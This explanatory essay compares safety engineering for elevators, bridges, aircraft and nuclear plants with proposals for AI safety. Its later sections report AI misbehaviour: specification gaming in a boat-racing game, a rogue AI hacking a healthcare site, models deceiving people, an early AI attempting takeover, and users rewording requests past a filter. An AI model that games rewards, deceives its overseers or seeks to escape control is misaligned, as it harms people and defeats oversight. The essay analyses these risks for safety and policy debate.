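# What AI safety can learn from elevators, bridges and aircraft

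## How elevators, bridges and aircraft are kept safe

Safety engineering deals with how machines and structures fail and how to keep those failures from hurting people. It matters most in safety-critical industries such as aviation, where a product's failure can kill people or do great damage. Most of its methods are old. Engineers build things stronger than seems necessary, add a second device in case the first one breaks, write down what has worked, test before use, and try to learn why something broke. The passenger elevator is a good first example because almost everyone has ridden in one and it uses almost all of these methods.

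### What has to fail before an elevator falls

In most tall buildings, the elevator car hangs from steel ropes that run over a grooved wheel and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the wheel, and friction moves the ropes. Engineers call this a traction elevator. They define a hazard as a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. A car full of people forty metres above the bottom of a shaft is in a hazardous state even if nothing goes wrong.

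An elevator car can fall only if all its ropes break. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, writes the main American rules. Its *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2004) requires at least three ropes on a traction elevator. (The figures here are from the 2004 edition, which ASME has since revised.) One rope must carry a metal tag showing the ropes' breaking strength and the month and year they were installed. The code also bans reusing ropes from one elevator on another.

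If all the ropes break, the car picks up speed, and so does a thinner rope that moves with it and runs around a wheel called the speed governor. On an elevator with a normal speed of 2.5 metres per second, a switch on the governor cuts the power by about 2.8 metres per second, which helps if the motor is at fault but can't stop a car without ropes. By the time the car reaches 3.15 metres per second, the governor must grip the thin rope. The car keeps moving, so the held rope pulls a set of jaws on the car frame against the steel guide rails. These jaws, called safeties, must stop a fully loaded car within 1.7 metres but take at least half a metre to do it, because too abrupt a stop would hurt the passengers. ASME requires the safeties to work by mechanical force alone, with no electric, hydraulic or pneumatic device applying them or holding them back, so a power cut cannot disable them.

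The buffers at the bottom of the shaft are there for a car that overshoots the lowest floor. They are springs under slow elevators and oil-filled cylinders under faster ones. ASME sizes an oil buffer for a car that arrives at 115% of its normal speed, or about 2.9 metres per second in this example. A car in free fall from 30 metres would arrive at about 24 metres per second, far faster than the buffer is designed for, although people often describe buffers as the last defence against a fall.

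The remaining safeguard is periodic inspection, which state and local authorities in the United States require (McCann and Zaleski, 2006, *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators*). An inspector can find a fraying rope or a sticking governor while the other safeguards still work.

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one part or safeguard that can do the same protective job. Elevators have extra ropes in case one fails, and safeties that hold the car by the rails if all the hoisting ropes break. But in 1945 a bomber flew into the Empire State Building and cut both the hoisting ropes and the governor rope of one elevator. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

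Elevator safety brakes go back to Elisha Otis, a mechanic in Yonkers, New York, who built one for a hoist in 1852. Otis fixed a wagon spring to the top of the platform and hung the platform from it, so the pull of the rope kept the spring bent. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and its ends caught in toothed rails on either side, so the rope's failure itself applied the brake. By 1854 hoists were common, but riding in them was dangerous. That year, Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York and had an assistant cut the rope. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped.

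The written rules came much later. A technical standard is an agreed document setting out how to design, build or test something. ASME published its first one for elevators in January 1921, with help from manufacturers, insurers and regulators. Its committee soon realised that it did not know enough about safeties and oil buffers. From 1926 a subcommittee tested both extensively at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, until the war interrupted its meetings in 1940. A complete rewrite for the 1955 edition took fifteen subcommittees and more than 150 people. The 2004 edition was the seventeenth, and ASME had already scheduled a 2022 edition when it published the *Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators* (2019).

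ASME cannot compel anyone to follow its code, but states and cities do so by writing all or part of it into law. The rope formula in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* is a state regulation and uses the same quantities as ASME's. Some parts also need certification, an authority's formal confirmation that a design meets the required standard. Each type of oil buffer, for example, must pass a set of tests and be certified before anyone may install it.

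### How many people elevators kill

Elevators killed about 26 people a year in the United States between 1992 and 2003, according to McCann and Zaleski. Fourteen of the 26 were working on or near an elevator, and about half of these workers fell down a shaft. The other twelve were passengers, and the typical passenger death did not involve a falling car. Of the 68 people who died while using an elevator at work over those twelve years, 18 died because a door opened with no car behind it, and others got caught in a door or between the car and the shaft.

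Once falling cars are rare, the remaining deaths come from hazards that Otis's brake does not prevent. The 2004 code covers several of them. If a car drifts away from a landing with its doors open, an emergency brake must stop it within 1.22 metres. The same brake, or another one, must stop a car that moves upward out of control, which can happen because a nearly empty car weighs less than its counterweight. This brake must be independent of the ordinary one, and the detector that triggers it must still work if a single relay or the software fails.

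The safety record is worse for the people who build and repair elevators. Elevator-related deaths in construction doubled from 14 in 2003 to 28 in 2016, after peaking at 37 in 2015, according to ISHN's *Elevator related construction fatalities on the rise*.

Elevators kill roughly 30 Americans a year. A popular comparison puts deaths on stairs at some 12,000, about 400 times as many, but that figure is doubtful. CDC (2022), the US public health agency, counted 36,508 deaths in 2020 from falls of every kind among people aged 65 and over, so stairs would have to account for about a third of that number. Death certificates that name stairs or steps number only in the low thousands a year. Campbell, who went through the CDC's records for 1999 to 2020 in *Revisiting Death by Falls*, complains that many certificates don't specify the kind of fall, so the count surely misses some stair deaths, but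 probably not enough to bring the total to 12,000.

Part of the trouble may be how falls are categorized. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Death and Injury Report 2024* groups stairs with ramps, landings and floors, so a fall on a flat kitchen floor counts toward the same total as a fall down a staircase. The National Floor Safety Institute, an industry body, has put deaths from stairs, ramps and landings at 36,338 a year. That figure probably includes every kind of fall, since it is very close to the CDC's 2020 total for all falls among older people.

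The ratio of stair deaths to elevator deaths depends heavily on who is counted. If stairs kill 2,500 people a year, an illustrative figure, the ratio is nearer 100 than 400 when elevator workers are included, and about 200 when only users are counted.

The comparison also leaves out how often people use elevators and stairs. Americans make about 18 billion elevator trips a year, or about one a week per person, according to Live Science's *Despite Fatal NYC Accident, Elevators Still Safer than Stairs*, which took the number from a consumer website. Nobody seems to have a good count of trips on stairs, but if the average American goes up or down five flights a day, the total is around 600 billion a year, more than thirty times as many. On that assumption, a 400-fold difference in deaths shrinks to about 12-fold per use, and a 100-fold difference to about threefold.

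Frailty also distorts the comparison between stairs and elevators. Campbell found that death rates from almost every kind of fall rise with age, and the rate for stairs is highest among people aged 85 and over. A stumble that bruises a forty-year-old can kill a ninety-year-old, so stair deaths partly reflect the age of the people using the stairs. Elevators are probably still safer per trip, but the passenger death rate alone is better evidence for elevator engineering. Twelve passenger deaths a year over 18 billion trips is less than one death per billion trips, though both numbers are rough and come from different years.

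### How much stronger than necessary

A safety margin is the amount by which a part's strength exceeds the greatest load expected on it. Engineers usually write it as a ratio and call it the factor of safety. For elevator ropes ASME gives the formula

f = S × N / W

where S is the breaking strength of one rope, N is the number of ropes under load, and W is the heaviest static load on all of them together, with the car full.

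Suppose an elevator car weighs 2,500 kilograms with its passengers and hangs on six ropes that each break at 50 kilonewtons. The car pulls on the ropes with a force of 2,500 × 9.81 newtons, or about 24.5 kilonewtons. Together the ropes can hold 300 kilonewtons, which gives a safety factor of about 12.2. ASME requires a factor of at least 10.25 for a normal speed of 2.5 metres per second.

| Ropes intact | Combined strength | Margin | Meets the minimum of 10.25? |
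|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 300 kN | 12.2 | yes |
| 5 | 250 kN | 10.2 | no, just short |
| 4 | 200 kN | 8.2 | no |
| 1 | 50 kN | 2.0 | no |

With two ropes gone, the remaining four could still hold eight such cars, but the elevator has been out of compliance since it lost the first rope. Margins work in practice largely because losing margin counts as a failure long before anyone is in danger, which leaves time to notice and repair the problem. A rope that snaps while five others hold is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

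A single rope gives a safety factor of 2, but engineers ask for 10 partly because the formula covers only a car at rest. Accelerating the car upward at one metre per second squared adds about a tenth to the load. The ropes also bend over the wheel on every trip, and their wires gradually break. They rust, and they never share the load quite equally. Faster elevators are harder on their ropes, and ASME's minimum safety factor for passenger elevators rises with rope speed, from 7.60 for the slowest to 11.90 for the fastest. The minimum for freight elevators is about a tenth lower throughout.

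The required safety factor also depends on the material. For the parts of an oil buffer, ASME accepts a factor of 3 if the metal stretches by at least a fifth before it breaks, 5 if it stretches by less than a tenth, and 10 for cast iron. Steel that stretches gives some warning before it breaks, while cast iron cracks without warning and varies more from one casting to the next. So the margin mostly allows for what the engineer does not know, and a part with a factor of 10 is not necessarily safer than one with a factor of 3.

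### From margins to probabilities

Engineers who design bridges and buildings have gone beyond a single factor of safety, which covers everything uncertain about a structure together, even though some of it is far more uncertain than the rest. For example, the weight of a concrete floor is much easier to predict than the weight of the crowd that will stand on it in thirty years.

American structural codes therefore use a method called load and resistance factor design. The designer multiplies each load by its own factor, multiplies the calculated strength by a factor below one, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the sum of the increased loads. For an ordinary floor, the usual factors are 1.2 for the structure's own weight, 1.6 for people and furniture, and 0.9 for the strength of a steel beam. If the two loads are 100 units each, the beam needs a calculated strength of (120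 + 160) / 0.9, or about 311 units, which is about 1.6 times the expected load of 200. This margin is smaller than an elevator rope's because the beam doesn't wear from running over a wheel. Bridge codes use the same method with different factors.

The factors themselves come from a calculation about probability. Both the strength of a part and the load on it vary around an average, and the part fails if the load turns out higher than the strength. The reliability index, written β, expresses how far apart the two are:

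β = (average strength − average load) / √(σ² of strength + σ² of load)

σ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, and β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each value of β corresponds to one probability of failure.

Suppose the average load is 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the average strength is 195 with a standard deviation of 20. Then β is 95 / 25, or 3.8. The Eurocodes, the European structural standards, set 3.8 as the target for ordinary structures over 50 years, which means a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. For structures whose collapse would have very serious consequences, the target is 4.3, which means a probability of a little under 1 in 100,000.

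If the scatter in strength doubles from 20 to 40, for example because the steel comes from a mill with poor quality control, the average margin is still 1.95. But β falls to about 2.2, and the probability of failure rises to about 1.3%, which is roughly 180 times higher. An engineer therefore can't judge safety from the margin alone, and also needs measurements of how much strengths and loads vary. Structural engineers have those measurements because they have spent a very long time breaking beams and weighing traffic.

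The 7 in 100,000 figure accounts for ordinary variation in loads and materials but not for blunders, which cause a large share of real collapses, so it is not a forecast of how many bridges will fall. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007 and killed 13 people, largely because its designers had made some of the steel connecting plates about half as thick as they should have been. Load factors don't cover a mistake like that, but an independent check of the drawings might have caught it.

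### One in a billion

An airliner cannot be built with safety margins as large as an elevator's. Its structure has to withstand only 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service, because more metal would leave less capacity for passengers and fuel. Aviation therefore relies more on redundancy and detailed proof of safety before use.

American and European regulators ask manufacturers to list every failure condition, such as losing all control of the aircraft's pitch, and to rank each by its consequences. A condition that would probably destroy the aircraft counts as catastrophic. The manufacturer must show that each catastrophic condition has a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is. The limit is about one in ten million for conditions that could seriously injure or kill a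 few people, and one in 100,000 for those that mainly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the accident rate at the time. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

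A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check the target by flying one aircraft and waiting. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual components. If two control channels each fail about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the target. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the channels fail independently, and a lot of work in certifying an aircraft goes into defending that assumption.

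Airline travel is now very safe. A passenger on a US airline has a less than 1 in 98 million risk of dying, according to *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, by Higgins, an aviation researcher at the University of North Dakota. Worldwide, airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or one for roughly every six million flights. Such figures fluctuate because fatal accidents are so rare. In January 2025, a single collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington killed 67 people.

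The accident rate is also much higher than one in a billion, which is consistent with the target because the target applies to one failure condition at a time, and only in the aircraft's own systems. It doesn't cover pilots, weather, maintenance or air traffic control, where aviation has relied more on investigating accidents and sharing reports of near misses. The early record was poor. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, and describes how even the alarm for a pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear was introduced only after crashes.

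### Safety that nobody thinks about

Political scientists use the word salience for how much attention the public pays to an issue compared with other issues. The minimum factor of safety for an elevator rope moving at 2.5 metres per second has almost none. Otis needed an audience because nobody would ride in an elevator without first believing in the brake. The committees that came afterwards did not need one, and their work could fairly be called low-salience safety engineering, meaning protective work that a product's users never think about. Passengers don't have to know how many ropes an elevator has, as long as someone else has the job of knowing. Whether it matters who has that job, and who watches them when the public does not, is partly a political question.

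Some researchers and officials now want to make advanced AI safe in much the same way, through margins, redundancy, technical standards, proof of safety before use and investigation of failures. They want its users to have to think about safety no more than elevator passengers think about the ropes. It is unclear whether this can work for a technology that has no agreed measure of strength or load to put into a formula like ASME's.

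## The case for applying established safety engineering to AI

The people most confident that these methods can work for AI tend to think AI researchers should never have set them aside. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in March 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. Achiam most wanted them to find the hazards in their systems, rank them, and write up the analysis so that others could follow it. The post, which appears in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, was aimed at people who, like Achiam, worry about existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently wrecks humanity's future). It called their "wholesale rejection" of other fields' practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made.

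This argument is a reconstruction, because the social media post behind it leaves out most of the reasoning. Most serious accidents come from the way parts, people and incentives interact, and seldom from a single broken part alone. Other industries learned this through deaths. The methods they then developed don't depend on the kind of machine, so AI developers should start from those methods and depart from them only for a stated reason.

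### Accidents in which nothing broke

In March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open, took on water and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The doors worked, but the crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had left for the bridge, because his orders also required him to be there at departure. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no light to show whether they were shut, because the owners had turned down requests for one. Managers were also pressing crews to sail early.

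In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out a general theory of accidents that fits cases like this one. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that nobody can find it by inspecting the components one at a time. Reliability is a property of components, but a reliable valve that opens at the wrong moment can kill people, and an unreliable one may hurt nobody if the plant shuts down safely whenever the valve sticks.

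Leveson and Clark Turner investigated accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. One cause was a programming error that could make the machine fire a beam meant for one kind of treatment while its parts were in position for another, if an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly enough. The older Therac-20 had the same error in its software, but separate hardware interlocks cut the beam, and the only symptom was blown fuses. The manufacturer had left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Studying the code alone could not have shown whether the error was lethal, because that depended on the hardware.

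The manufacturer had done a safety analysis, but it left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Operators had grown used to frequent error messages and to pressing a key to continue.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every system has limits it must stay within (a ferry must not sail with its doors open), and someone or something has to enforce them. Enforcing a limit requires a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a roughly correct picture of the system's state. The captain at Zeebrugge could stop the ship but had no feedback, so his picture was wrong. The company controlled the captain, and maritime authorities controlled the company, so an investigator who follows Leveson keeps moving up this chain until the explanation includes budgets and laws. Leveson based a hazard-analysis method,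 STPA, on this theory.

On this account, an AI model is a component, and whether it is safe depends on the system it is part of. The same model could be harmless when it drafts letters for someone who reads them, and dangerous when it has the passwords to a hospital's systems and nobody reviews what it does.

The theory's breadth is also a weakness. An investigator can find some missing feedback or some pressure to save money after almost any accident, but many ferries with hurried managers arrive safely, so finding these conditions does not prove that they contributed to the accident.

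### Methods that outlived their machines

Proponents of applying established safety engineering to AI see no reason for developers to wait for accidents of their own before doing what boilermakers and airlines already do. In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state passed boiler rules two years later. About ten years after the explosion, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national boiler code, and it later wrote the elevator code. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency two years later.

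Established safety methods can help with AI only if they work on machines their inventors never had in mind, and several do. In the early 1960s engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from an accident and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nuclear and aircraft engineers adopted the method, although reactors and airliners have little in common.

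Safety integrity levels are a second example. Engineers use them to grade how dependable a safeguard must be, whether it is a valve or a computer program. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the levels as follows:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
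| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level about once in ten years, and the public will accept a burst tank once in 5,000 years. The safeguard has to cut the risk by a factor of 500 (5,000 / 10). It can therefore fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%, which puts it at level 2.

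An engineer could grade in the same way a filter that stops an AI model from giving instructions for a weapon. If the filter misses one request in 50, it is at level 1. But the number means less here than it does for the tank, because the method assumes that demands on a safeguard arrive more or less at random. That assumption is reasonable for pressure in a tank, but a person who wants the instructions can keep rewording the request until the filter misses.

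Safety engineers have long dealt with some of the failures that AI researchers study. One is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Engineers who write requirements for drones and delivery robots face the same problem, so they assume the machine will take each requirement in the narrowest and least convenient sense. Because no list of rules covers everything, they also restrict where the machine may operate, add safeguards that don't depend on the instructions, and ask outsiders to look for gaps.

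Gaps in requirements cause similar failures in AI models and other engineered systems, which suggests that AI developers could avoid some problems by hiring safety engineers. There is a difference of degree, though, because a delivery robot mostly runs into such gaps by accident, while training can reward an AI model for finding them. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can write an adequate specification for a general-purpose model.

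*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, describes AI as the latest in a long line of engineered systems and calls it "ahistorical" to treat AI as an outlier. It concludes that lawmakers could avoid relearning the same lessons by borrowing from the way the US government certifies aircraft, monitors drugs for side effects once they are on sale, and manages cybersecurity risk.

Not everyone in established safety fields expects their methods to transfer to AI unchanged. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026), a charity with roots in ship inspection, commissioned a literature review on AI in engineered systems that covers critical infrastructure, worker safety and the environment. Coldicutt's *An end to end view of AI safety* reports the review's finding that safe adoption "is not a given" and will require new forms of assurance, or ways to justify confidence in a system. This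 finding is consistent with starting from existing methods, but fits less well with Achiam's confidence that adopting them will be enough.

### The charge that AI companies kept only the words

Heidy Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer who also works on power grids, nuclear plants and weapons, according to the Computer Says Maybe podcast *Computer Says Kill*. Khlaaf is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf and a colleague there, Sarah Myers West, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means using the terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. In an AI Now Institute statement, Khlaaf describes an "erosion of tried-and-true evaluation approaches".

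An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. But AI companies often use the word to mean alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Khlaaf and West object that a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people.

The term "red-teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering equivalent is stress testing, which pushes a system to the edge of its operating conditions, and complain that AI red teams seldom say what those conditions are. They make a similar criticism of safety cases, which are structured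 arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Khlaaf and West object to general-purpose tests of AI. Aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements, and there is no certificate for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether an army should use it to pick targets. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

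They think the main thing AI safety lacks is an agreed limit on risk. They take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed that nobody's yearly risk of death should exceed 1 in 10,000, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. If everyone in a country of 340 million people faced the higher risk, about 34,000 would die each year, compared with three or four at the lower risk. Starr also thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

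AI developers, by contrast, have promised that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying a number of deaths or a probability. They estimate the risk and decide how much of it everyone else will bear. Özcan adds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that other high-risk industries undergo repeated outside inspections, while oversight of AI rests mostly on voluntary commitments.

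The complaint about vocabulary is serious when an official buying a system for a power station or an army assumes that "red-teamed" means it meets the standards the official is used to. Otherwise it is minor, since words often change meaning between fields. The lack of a limit on risk is the stronger point, because without one nobody can say whether a safeguard is good enough, however carefully a developer has tested it.

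Khlaaf and West insist on assessing a system for a stated use, which is harder to do for a chatbot that people use for whatever they like. They would reply that assessors can still examine particular uses, and that nobody should put a general model into a weapon before someone has examined that use. They also accept that capability tests can be useful when evaluators design them with safety methods in mind.

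Khlaaf and West think the change in the meaning of "safety" has also been politically harmful. Power plants are reliable partly because generations of engineers worried about safety, yet JD Vance, the US vice president, said in 2025 that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety".

### Extinction, or the systems already in use

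Achiam and Khlaaf both want AI developers to use established methods, but they disagree about which dangers to apply them to. Achiam wrote in 2023 that existential risk is "real, even if unlikely", and so presumably thinks it belongs in the hazard analysis alongside other hazards. People who share this view want the discipline of nuclear safety to cover the worst outcomes too. They ask who has the authority to stop a release, what evidence that person needs to see, and how the company treats an engineer who objects. These questions need answers for risks ranging from a wrong diagnosis to human extinction.

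Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, responded to warnings of human extinction in September 2026 by calling for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and airplanes (Khanna, 2026). Developers would need certification that they can contain a model, with kill switches and a requirement for human permission to rewrite it. They would face criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Khanna also wants mandatory insurance and whistleblower protection.

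Khlaaf wants regulators to enforce existing standards on present uses of AI and distrusts talk of extinction. According to press summaries from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told *Nature* in September 2026 that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings is a much greater concern than the threat to humanity, and called the latter "fear-mongering". Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Khlaaf and West also argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use speculative dangers and fear of China to justify putting AI into military systems faster and with weaker checks.

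The demand for falsifiability is partly justified, but established safety engineering doesn't always meet it either. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation, when no large American power plant had suffered a full meltdown. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target can't be tested directly either. Such figures are credible because engineers calculate them from the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data for human extinction, so Khlaaf is right to distrust a figure such as 10%. But analysts list hazards before they know how probable they are, so a hazard can be listed even if its probability is still a guess.

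Starr's work also partly supports Khlaaf's opponents. Starr distinguishes the yearly risk to one person from the risk of a single event that kills many. Khlaaf and West associate a heavy emphasis on the second kind of risk with autocracies, but acknowledge that democracies weigh both. Extinction is the extreme case of an event that kills many, so a regulator who followed Starr could hardly refuse to consider it.

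Both camps can cite recent incidents. In 2025 Khlaaf and West called worries about models acting autonomously speculative. By October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* described a rogue AI that had hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. But after a 2026 hack involving OpenAI reached data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped it much earlier. If that is right, the danger was real but the remedy already existed. Ordinary security still might not hold against a much more capable system.

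### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Arguments for applying safety engineering to AI often refer to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They deal with the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, or safety regulation within one country. Only the works on domestic regulation are mainly about safety engineering. Much of the rest is about weapons, so someone can accept that AI is like nuclear technology without agreeing that lessons from reactor safety apply to it.

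The works on domestic regulation look at nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Some call for developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Others suggest that developers define reportable incidents in advance. Nuclear liability law is another model. It often makes the plant's operator liable for an accident, caps that liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz finds these works quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks.

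Some of that optimism probably comes from how Hatz chose the works. The review covers only works that engage with the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so researchers who found nothing worth borrowing were less likely to be included. The recommendations are also untested, so the optimism is not evidence that a nuclear-style regulator could handle an AI company.

The comparison misleads most when people try to copy an institution whole. Software is much harder to track than uranium, which is a problem for proposals to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and no AI event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Some researchers would control advanced chips as governments control uranium, but chips are harder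 to detect because they are not radioactive, and a thief who copies a trained model gets around much of the control on hardware. Scholars also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

Hatz's main finding is that researchers can learn from the comparison even if the two cases are not closely alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, feel freer to propose ambitious plans because others did so before, and study failures. For example, Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Khlaaf and West are similarly selective, rejecting the arms-race parallel but keeping Starr's limits on risk.

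Hatz also reports that Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A fixed limit on risk would help, since a company could not trade all of its added safety for speed. Better safety methods without such a limit might achieve less than Achiam hoped.

### What would count against the view

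If the view is right, investigators of AI accidents should keep finding causes that Leveson would recognise, such as a system with access it did not need or an operator without feedback. That alone would be weak support, because such causes are easy to find in hindsight. Most of the accidents should also involve hazards that someone had already listed. Developers that apply the methods thoroughly should have fewer serious incidents than similar developers that don't, though that comparison will be difficult while only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

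A series of serious accidents that competent hazard analysts had failed to foresee would weaken the case for this view. Evidence that safeguards become less reliable as models improve would also weaken it, because an engineer who rates a safeguard today assumes that it will face much the same demands next year. Khlaaf's version would also be weaker if AI became dependable in hospitals and weapons and then caused a kind of disaster that the standards for those uses don't cover.

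The case is harder to test when it extends to human extinction. If humanity survives, nobody will be able to tell whether the methods saved it or the danger never existed. The most telling evidence would be a smaller incident in which an AI system escaped its developer's control even though the developer had done what the engineers asked by listing the hazard, restricting the system's access, keeping separate safeguards working and letting outsiders check them.

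## The case that superhuman AI breaks the comparison

Engineers would learn a great deal from an AI system that escaped its developer and did limited damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone will be left alive to study the first serious failure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

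Adler, a former OpenAI employee, stresses in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares think people could learn to make superhuman AI safe by trial and error, as they did with flight, if the errors were survivable. But they think the problem combines three difficulties that engineers more often face separately. Kraus (2025) summarizes these in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: some faults in a space probe show up only after launch, a nuclear reaction can escalate faster than people respond, and a computer system has to withstand intelligent attackers.

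### No repairs after launch

By November 1982 NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, and its battery was wearing out. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio in case something went wrong. Engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) to argue that repair mechanisms help a great deal, but that if the mechanism itself breaks, the probe is as far out of reach as ever. AI developers can retrain a model or switch it off, but only while the model can't prevent them.

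A careful test on Earth might have caught the Viking error, as one reader of the essay objected. Yudkowsky's other example, the Mars Observer probe, is harder to dismiss. NASA lost contact with the $813 million spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked during the eleven-month flight, and fuel and oxidiser vapours collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts in a vacuum chamber but could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

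This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained or tested and those in which it is used. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI faces an extreme version of it, because developers can test their methods only before any AI could kill everyone, but the methods have to work afterwards. Developers can hardly run a harmless test on an AI that can really take over, because the test is harmless only if the AI can't. They could stage a fake opportunity, but in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to fall for it differs from one that recognises a real opportunity. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars, which doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

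The critics mostly accept that some AI will eventually be the first one able to take over, but they disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. One participant in an online debate about the book suggested that an early system might even attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to come along later. A failed attempt would be a warning, and incidents such as the 2026 hack involving OpenAI have already given developers failures to study.

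Yudkowsky does not deny that people learn from weaker systems, but he asks whether they will learn enough. Marks replies in the comments on the essay that this is a question of quantity, which the essay does nothing to settle. Marks seems right. Mars Observer is evidence that good engineers can fail when they have only one try, but Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, landed safely. The Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that Yudkowsky uses as a third example, is equally ambiguous. France had no second chance when German troops came through the Ardennes forest in 1940, but Germany was gambling too, and its plan worked. A rogue AI might also have only one try. The historical cases do show that the consequences of being wrong about superhuman AI would be unusual. As Adler notes, a space agency that loses a probe can try again after a few years' work and for hundreds of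 millions of dollars.

### Fast processes and narrow margins

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others. Engineers write k for the number of splits in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the power is steady, and above 1 it grows. Fortunately, when uranium-235 splits, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge seconds late. As long as the reaction needs those late neutrons to sustain itself, the power grows slowly enough to control.

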